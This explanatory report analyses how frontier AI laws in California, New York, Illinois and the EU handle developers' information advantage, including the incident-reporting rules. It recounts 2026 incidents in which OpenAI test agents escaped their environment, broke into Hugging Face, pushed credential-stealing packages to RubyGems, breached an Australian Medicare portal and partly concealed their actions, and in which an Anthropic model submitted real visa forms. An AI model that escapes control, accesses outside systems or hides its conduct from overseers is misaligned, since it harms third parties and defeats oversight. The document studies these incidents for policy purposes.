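# Writing regulatory requirements for frontier AI when developers know more than regulators

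## What does a frontier AI developer know that a regulator does not?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law on the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The European Union's rules for such models began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. In each of these places, lawmakers had to write requirements for developers that had an information advantage over them. The developers knew much more about what the models can do, how staff tested them and what went wrong along the way.

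A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by slipping out of human control. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts as developers only the organisations that design and train complete systems, which at the time meant a handful of private companies. This excludes the far larger number of businesses that build products on someone else's model. American state laws instead cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

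### What the developer holds

Some models have no users outside the company that made them. Developers test a new model, and often put their own staff to work with it, before any customer sees it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model when it deploys the model, and deploying means making it available to a third party. A model that only the company's engineers use triggers no such report. What the state receives about internal use is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer itself specifies. (In New York the regulator has to agree to the other schedule.)

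The developer also has the training records, which show how much computing power it used, which data it trained on, and what changes its engineers made partway through. These records are needed even to determine whether the law covers a company, because the count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and outsiders don't have the logs to add it up. The California Legislature evidently saw this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to seek definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

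A developer's test results contain even more information that a regulator lacks. Buhl and colleagues outlined the evidence a developer would need to argue that a system is safe enough to release: a report on how it identified the risks, a record of whom it consulted, the method, results and script of each evaluation, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to its abilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and results, but a summary can omit much of this detail. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may pass with better tools or a hundred tries, so a reader who does not know how hard the testers pushed cannot judge how reliable a reassuring score is.

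Developers also know more about incidents than they must report. California requires them to report critical safety incidents on a form that must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The company has the full log, and it also knows about near misses, which it doesn't have to report. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

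The cost of precautions is the hardest thing for a regulator to see. A regulator doesn't know how much revenue a company loses if it delays a release by three weeks for more tests, or how many legitimate requests a stricter filter blocks. It needs those figures to require a precaution only where it is worth the money, but the company that supplies them gains if they look high.

Developers also have gaps in their knowledge of their own models. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so a company can release a model without knowing everything it can do. On some questions the developer knows more than the regulator but still doesn't know the answer, and a disclosure requirement can't produce information that nobody has.

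### Hidden facts, hidden effort and proof

Economists divide information advantages into two kinds, hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is a fact about the thing itself, such as whether an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Hidden action is what a party did or failed to do, such as whether the safety team spent six weeks trying to draw that ability out of the model or ran a standard questionnaire one afternoon. The two call for different remedies. A regulator with access to the model could run its own tests for the dangerous ability, but those tests wouldn't show how much care the developer had taken. Outcomes don't reliably show this either, since careful developers can be unlucky and careless ones can go years without an incident.

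A second distinction is between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the regulator can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a court or other enforcer at reasonable cost. Suppose a company presents its weapons tests to an official at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. She has seen other companies' tests and realises that these testers gave up early. She can observe the lack of care, but to punish it, her office would have to show how much effort would have been enough. Without an agreed standard, the company can answer that its own judgement was reasonable. By contrast, a dated copy of the company's website would prove whether it had posted its safety framework (the document in which it states how it will assess and reduce severe risks) by a given date.

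An enforcer can only punish what it can prove, and the penalty clause in SB 53 mostly covers violations that can be proved. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. It is easy to prove that a document is missing, but proving a breach of the framework may be easy or close to impossible, depending on how precisely the company wrote the framework. The California Legislature wrote in its opening findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", yet the binding sections contain no general duty to take care.

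Lawyers and economists also distinguish ex ante measures, which apply before an event, from ex post measures, which apply after it. A duty to assess a model before release is ex ante, while incident reports and damages are ex post. Evidence tends to improve with time, because a model's danger can only be forecast before release, while an accident leaves logs and witnesses, though by then people have been harmed.

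### Why a legal text leaves gaps

Any rule written in advance will fail to cover some later situations or be unclear about them. Private contracts have the same problem, and four reasons explain much of it.

Sometimes nobody foresees a problem that a rule should cover. A legislature writing rules in early 2022, before chatbots were widely used, would probably not have thought to mention a model that deceives the company monitoring it. By 2025, California's lawmakers had included such deception in their list of critical safety incidents, but the list still omits any kind of incident that nobody has foreseen yet.

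In other cases the drafters recognize the problem but cannot define it precisely. All three state laws require a new public report when a developer has "substantially modified" a model. The Illinois act leaves the term undefined, as the legal-analysis site Mondaq pointed out, and California requires a large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Researchers have had the same difficulty. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulatory use.

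A clear rule can also fail because violations are hard to prove. "Test the model as hard as a determined attacker would" is easy to understand, but an enforcer who did not see the testing has little chance of showing that a company disobeyed it. Lawmakers who expect this problem tend to leave the rule out or replace it with one whose violation is easier to prove.

Lawmakers also leave some cases uncovered because negotiating the wording takes time and complying with each duty costs money. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks, and that further legislation "may be needed at that time". Until then, it preferred to spare those companies the burden.

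It is often hard to tell from a law's text why it has a particular gap. SB 53 has two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under the one in the chapter on reporting, a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while under the one in the chapter on whistleblower protection, property damage is enough. The drafters had plainly thought of property damage and had wording for it, so the narrower reporting duty must have some other explanation, perhaps the cost of handling more reports or a compromise made while negotiating the bill.

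### The four laws in December 2026

The three American laws share most of their wording. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this version adopted California's thresholds but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which added a yearly independent audit. The EU AI Act covers AI much more broadly, but only its rules for providers of general-purpose models matter here. The most demanding of those rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a potential for large-scale harm.

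| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; "large" ones have group revenue above $500 million | All: public report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: publish and follow a safety framework, send summaries of internal-use risk | Since January 1, 2026 |
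| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower section. Large: also register with the state | From January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also register and hire an independent auditor every year | Act and registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
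| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic-risk models, a status presumed above 10^25 operations | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content. Systemic risk: notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours in all three states. The Illinois act takes effect in 2027, but many of its substantive duties start a year later, according to the National Law Review. In Europe, lawmakers recently postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models.

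The EU regulator has by far the strongest tools for finding out what a developer knows. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In California the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU maximum would be $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, and far more for the biggest technology groups.

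New York is still setting up its oversight system. The state has opened a registration portal, and DIGIT, a new body inside the Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Congress could still override the state laws in the American rows of the table. As of late November no federal statute did so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three states have regulated. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed letting states keep laws that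 are more protective than the bill.

### What governments know that developers do not

Developers also lack some information. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign services are trying to steal model weights, or which groups are looking for help with a weapon, and this would help a company decide how much to spend on security. It is hard to tell from public sources how much of this information reaches the officials who supervise AI. According to Mondaq, a recent executive order created a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model within it. This suggests that officials in Washington believe the agency has relevant expertise, but it does not show what the agency knows.

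There is better evidence for regulators' second advantage, which is that they hear from several companies at once. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from every developer the law covers, while each developer sees only its own incidents. The European Commission has described a year of "technical compliance dialogues" in which the AI Office received information from the providers of the most advanced models and pressed them to improve their risk assessments. An official who has read several companies' test methods can pick out the weakest, which no company can do from its own files alone. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the AI Office also takes confidential tips from people who work with developers and has a separate channel for businesses that build on the developers'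 models. Those businesses may notice faults that the developer never logged.

Pooled information probably helps a regulator a good deal in comparing companies. It helps much less with a particular unreleased model, because most of it came from the developers. If every company omits the same awkward test, comparing their reports will not reveal the omission. The regulator also needs enough staff to read the material. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. New York is trying to gain expertise through a new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers'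 *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The companies get little of the pooled knowledge back quickly. Once a year, the three states will publish anonymised, aggregate findings from incident reports. California's reports begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

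## Can a law list in advance the AI behaviour it needs to cover?

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share AI models and data. California and the EU already required developers to report serious AI incidents. Lawmakers had defined these incidents before anything like this happened, so the break-in is a fair test of how well they can list incidents in advance.

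OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally restrain its models so that it could measure how good they were at hacking. Mondaq reports that, in OpenAI's assessment, the models inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to the test and went to extreme lengths to get them. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed or foreseen this. The incident involved roughly 1,200 agents (models carrying out long tasks on their own), 700 of which joined the attack, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI system it couldn't identify had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials. OpenAI learned of the break-in from that announcement and said five days later that the agents were its own.

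OpenAI later published a report and let outside investigators look into the incident, though California law did not require it to report anything. State officials said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### California's four categories

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and a developer has to report an event only if it fits at least one of them.

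One category covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including changing them or copying them out, if it results in death or bodily injury. The July break-in meets neither condition. Public accounts describe access to another company's datasets and credentials, not to a frontier model's weights, and nobody was injured.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This case fits the subject matter well, because SB 53's catastrophic risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. But the harm must include death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and a limited set of datasets and some credentials falls far below that threshold.

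The third category is loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 again requires death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into a hospital's network and the staff cut it off before any patient was harmed, the developer would not have to report the incident under this category.

The remaining category is deception. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody is injured. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, and some of the agents concealed what they were doing. The break-in therefore came closest to being reportable under this category. Whether it was reportable depends on what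 "materially increased" means, and SB 53 gives no baseline from which to measure the increase. A critic could argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company is exactly the kind of evidence the drafters had in mind. OpenAI could answer that it had removed safeguards on purpose, so the episode revealed little about the risk from the models its customers use. LawAI says a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence, and concludes that the break-in likely did not qualify as a critical safety incident.

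All four also require the incident to involve a frontier model. The break-in is attributed mainly to an internal OpenAI model, and public information doesn't confirm whether its training passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. If it didn't, even an injury caused by that model alone would not have been reportable.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the other two states, New York and Illinois, use essentially the same definition. None of the AI break-ins known by the end of November clearly met it.

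### Europe's "serious incident"

OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but it is much less clear that it had to. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
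- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is essentially a set of weights, while a system is a particular setup that uses a model for some purpose. The original proposal covered only systems with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added a section on models and required the providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents, but they did not change the definition.

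LawAI found that only the last of the four results could plausibly apply to the July break-in. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, at least where AI systems are concerned, and the agents damaged none. The Act, read literally, therefore did not require a report.

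The European Commission had noticed the mismatch before July. Its guidelines for model providers add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" to the definition. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. Neither document binds courts or companies, but the Commission is the only enforcer of the underlying rules and has said it will apply its own interpretation.

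Even the added words are open to argument. A company could argue that a breach "related to the model" means only an attack on the model, such as the theft of its weights. LawAI thinks the phrase also covers attacks by a model, because one of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights to an outside location. The Code of Practice supports this reading, since signatories must report if their model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach. EU courts also consider a provision's purpose, and this one exists so that the regulator learns about dangers it cannot see. That is a good argument, but no court has ruled on it, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to contest it. It is also unsettled how grave a breach must be to count as "serious".

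It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that the developer never released. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said its internal model was not intended for public release. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while it was already under way. Because the Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to make the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part in it. On that view, the duty to report depended on which models were in the test. On a narrow reading of the Act, a developer might not have to report an attack by unreleased models alone.

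The Commission reads the Act more broadly. One of its officials said that it will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports this statement and says the interpretation could lead to the first court fights over the rules. Other lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these incidents because, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains, it generally exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on sale, but not tests under real-world conditions. An evaluation that was supposed to stay sealed off but didn't does not clearly fit either category.

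The dispute may soon get an official answer. The AI Office found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, and in October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also gained access to outside systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could open in December or January. So far the Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the incidents affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests that its officials do not consider the link to Europe settled.

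### RubyGems and the Medicare portal

Everyone heard about the Hugging Face break-in because the victim announced it. Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light more slowly.

In May 2026 the agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of code written in the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal incident report with the AI Office, although the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. RubyGems is a harder case than Hugging Face because an attempt to steal credentials may not be a breach at all, let alone a serious one. OpenAI could therefore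 have decided in good faith not to report it, even if it accepted the Commission's guidelines in full.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a non-public portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation. The breach caused no death or injury that would have triggered a report in California. It is less clear whether EU rules required one. The Commission's official relied on a link to the EU market, and a breach of an Australian government portal has no obvious effect on that market. OpenAI has not said whether it notified the AI Office.

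A broader definition in California would have been of limited help to the Australian government. SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days, sooner than the month OpenAI took, but the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Australian government would have learned of the breach only if someone passed the report on.

### Why each gap was there

The gaps that these incidents exposed have different causes: lack of foresight, trouble with defining or proving something, and the cost of covering it.

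| Gap | Incidents affected | Most likely reason | Could better wording close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 requires death or injury for loss of control | Hugging Face, RubyGems, Medicare | Cost and political compromise | Yes |
| SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Hugging Face | Hard to define and to prove | Only by using a different test |
| EU definition written for systems | Hugging Face, probably the others | Not foreseen at first, then not corrected | Yes |
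| No agreed meaning of a "serious" cybersecurity breach in the EU | RubyGems above all | Hard to define | In part |
| EU doubt about models not on the market | Hugging Face | Choice to spare research, without foreseeing escapes | Yes, at some cost to research |
| Developer unaware of the event | Hugging Face | Hard to observe | No |

The injury requirement in SB 53 is the most important one and the hardest to attribute to a lack of foresight. California's drafters listed autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control among the catastrophic risks, so they had anticipated the kind of incident that happened in July, but they set the reporting threshold far above it. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly described the purpose of incident reporting as tracking "severe or high-risk events", and an event can be high-risk without hurting anyone. The most likely explanation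 is political. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and that SB 53 was a compromise that settled for transparency. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has since said that Newsom should have gone with the earlier one.

Lack of foresight is a better explanation in Europe, but only a partial one. People drafting rules for single-purpose AI systems in 2021 could not be expected to write a definition that suited a group of general-purpose agents. But lawmakers could have revised the definition when they added the rules on models, and the Commission's guidelines show that someone later noticed the problem. By then it was easier to publish an interpretation than to amend the Act.

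The last row of the table shows a problem that no definition can solve, however broad, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the companies' own announcements. Reporting duties already existed in several places but had revealed none of these incidents.

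### Proposals for a better list

The most detailed proposal for California comes from LawAI, in a set of recommended amendments to SB 53. Its main idea is to replace outcomes and judgements with observable events. A developer would have to report each of the following when it occurs, whether or not anyone comes to harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them
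- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it

Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage would also count if a model materially contributed to them in one of the areas of catastrophic risk or through automated AI research, with no minimum of 50 casualties. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so nobody would need to establish how much computing power went into the model involved. LawAI expects more efficient training to produce models that fall below the 10^26 threshold but are more capable than today's best.

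This wording would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare breach, since in both cases agents got into somebody else's systems without permission. It probably covers RubyGems as well, because some of the packages tried to steal credentials, although a lawyer might ask whether a failed attempt is an attack. Much of what SB 53 missed in 2026 could therefore have been described in advance, in a few lines, without predicting how the agents would do it.

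A list of AI behaviours written in advance can miss unusual incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anyone may submit a visa application, so this was not a cyberattack, and it is debatable whether the model circumvented any control. It's hard to imagine a legislator thinking of this behaviour beforehand, but a regulator might still want to hear about it, because an agency might process the next form a model submits.

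For cases like this, LawAI proposes a catch-all requirement that developers report near misses and any other incident they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Companies usually can't be sure how a regulator will later interpret such a broad standard. LawAI would therefore tie the duty to the developer's own belief, so a company that honestly saw no danger would not violate the rule by failing to report.

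That deals with the problem of fair notice, but it makes the duty hard to enforce, because a company's beliefs are hard to prove. A prosecutor could prove a violation if an employee had called an incident alarming in an internal message and the company hadn't reported it, but a cautious company would then have a reason to discourage staff from writing such messages. LawAI anticipates that companies might also avoid looking for incidents at all, and recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. This duty is the only part of its redrafted definition that addresses OpenAI's ignorance of the July break-in, though it reintroduces the word "reasonable", which someone will have to interpret.

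Near misses are difficult to define for the same reason. In its analysis of EU law, LawAI suggests covering them where they indicate "a material increase in systemic risk", but in its California recommendations it criticises a very similar phrase in SB 53 as too uncertain for a developer to apply. GovAI also wants reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The requirement to report incidents at these stages is much easier to put into law, because a company knows whether a model was in training when something happened.

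Europe could fix much of this without new legislation. The Commission could amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count and to state which near misses do. LawAI would also like the reporting duty to cover incidents involving chemical or biological risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, as well as unreleased models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it concedes that the Act may not support including unreleased models. Guidelines can be changed quickly, but they cannot bind a court, so a company that disagrees could still wait for a judge to decide. LawAI therefore suggests rewarding companies that report, for instance by protecting them from sanctions, as aviation regulators do.

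In a post on August 21, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI itself called on California to require monitoring of new models, during training and evaluation, for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These measures would address the problem of detection more directly than a new definition would, but they would cost money. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning of a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals. Kimura still thought the measures might be necessary. OpenAI had raised the same concern about smaller companies in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state requirements.

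Four weeks later Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It required state agencies to recommend, by November 16, an updated definition of critical safety incidents covering various kinds of loss of control, including the recently reported cases at large developers. Basing the definition on past incidents would make a repeat of the July incidents reportable, but it could miss new kinds of incident, just as SB 53 missed the July ones. As a partial remedy, LawAI recommends letting the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation.

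### The case for a short list

Some of the arguments for SB 53's narrow definition still hold after the summer of 2026. A company that can be fined for not filing a report needs to be able to tell, within days and from incomplete facts, whether it has to file one. An engineer can tell whether anyone died or was injured. But the need for certainty justifies clear categories, not high thresholds. An engineer can tell nearly as easily whether a model got into a computer system without permission, and that test would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

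The volume of reports is a stronger objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models did things that evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report that LawAI cites. If even a modest share involved a model circumventing a control, a duty to report every circumvention could send a small state office more trivial cases than it can review, and it could miss the few that matter. *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's (2026) report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists how to sort incident information among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

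This problem is more serious for some categories than others. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. That is one company's search of its own records, and Anthropic has disclosed further incidents since. Still, it suggests that a duty to report only unauthorised access to outside systems would produce a manageable number of reports, while a duty to report "circumvention of controls" might produce far too many. California could require reports only of unauthorised access, or also require reports of circumvention above a minimum level of seriousness, though that threshold would be somewhat vague.

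Defenders of the law also argue that it is too early to fix a long list. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and sees SB 53's reporting rules as a way to collect the information legislators need to write better ones. Ziosi describes the same dilemma, in which acting too soon could entrench ineffective rules and waiting could leave people exposed. But this reasoning supports a low reporting threshold better than a high one. A law meant to gather evidence about AI incidents gathers very little if companies don't have to report the incidents that occur. A mistaken reporting duty also does less harm than a mistaken ban, since the company loses some staff time but the model stays in use.

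Compliance burdens some developers more than others. SB 53's duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, including the smaller ones that don't have to publish a safety framework. Sending a short form a few times a year would hardly trouble them, but continuously monitoring every training run, as OpenAI proposed, might be a burden.

### Where the amendments stand

No amendment to California's definition had passed by early December 2026. The recommendations Newsom had ordered, published in November, would expand incident reporting and give the state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). They would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours (*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic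 releases*, CalMatters). None of this is binding without the legislature's approval (*California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, UA.News). Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (*Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, Newsroom America, 2026).

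The federal government has moved faster but with less legal force. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins.

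## What does incomplete-contract theory say about facts that cannot be seen or proved?

For about fifty years, economists have studied gaps in private contracts much like those in California's and Europe's reporting rules. Most of their examples involve buyers and sellers, or owners and managers. But the problem is often that one side can't see a fact, or that both sides can see it and neither can prove it, and a regulator of frontier AI faces both problems.

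### The contract that covers everything

Economists measure real agreements against an ideal called the complete contingent contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, define it as an enforceable agreement that sets one party's reward for every action it might take in every state of the world. A state of the world is one complete way things could turn out, including facts that only one party knows. Such a contract between a government and a frontier developer would specify what the developer must do for every possible model, test result and accident, and the penalty for doing anything else. The developer would then have no reason to do anything the public didn't want.

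Nobody can write such a contract. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a model and its circumstances combine into more than a million states, and each might require a different precaution. Even a simple agreement omits conditions that the parties take for granted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't mean to require delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but the agreement doesn't include these exceptions.

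Private contracts have gaps for the same four reasons SB 53 does, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that parties sometimes leave a gap they could have filled. Parties who expect to know more in a year may prefer to settle the point then, or to leave it to a court that will have the facts. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions follows the same reasoning.

### Hidden from the other party, or only from the court

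Economists have two bodies of theory about contracts under poor information, and the two lead to different advice.

Agency theory concerns a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more than the principal about her own effort or costs. The principal can't see the effort, but he can base the contract on any signal of it that a court can verify. For example, an owner who can't watch a manager can tie her pay to profit. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) counts such contracts as complete because they provide for everything that can happen. Because profit also depends on luck, tying pay to it exposes the manager to risk. This problem disappears if the manager doesn't mind risk and has enough money to buy the business from the owner for a lump sum. She then keeps every dollar that her effort brings in, so she has reason to make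 the right choices without being watched.

Incomplete-contract theory starts from a different problem, which can arise even when both parties know what happened. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) explains that the parties may have been unable to describe the possible states in enough detail for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later which one had occurred. A clause that depends on that fact then can't be enforced. The AI Office official who noticed careless testing but couldn't prove it is in the same position. An agency theorist would look for a provable sign of careless testing and attach a penalty to it. Hart and his co-authors asked instead who should have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

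### Residual control and hold-up

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Their simplest example is a publisher who pays a printer for a fixed number of copies and then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. They more or less equate ownership with this residual right to decide.

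In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract, and each then makes an investment that is worth most within the relationship. The investment might be effort, which no court can verify. Later, it becomes clear which decisions about the machines or other assets matter. These decisions were too complicated to specify in advance, but the managers can now bargain over them. Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining costs nothing and that both managers have the same information, so the two always agree on the decision with the highest joint value and split the gain equally. The advantage of owning an asset is that the owner can use it as he likes if the talks fail.

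The damage happens earlier, when the managers invest. Hart illustrates this with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Their contract can't cover every impurity that might matter, and ten years later ash turns out to be the important one. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up.

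Hold-up does harm even though the two sides always reach a deal. Suppose a boiler designed for the mine's cleaner coal costs 6, and is worth 10 if the mine supplies that coal and nothing otherwise. Building it would create a net gain of 4. But once the boiler is there, the mine's owner can withhold the coal until the plant agrees to share the 10. An equal split would leave the plant with 5, less than the 6 it spent, so the plant foresees the loss and doesn't build the boiler.

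Grossman and Hart derive the same result in general. In simplified notation, let B be a manager's benefit after investment costs, a the amount invested, and q the later decisions about the assets. The manager invests up to the point where

½ × ∂B(a, q if talks fail)/∂a + ½ × ∂B(a, q if talks succeed)/∂a = 0

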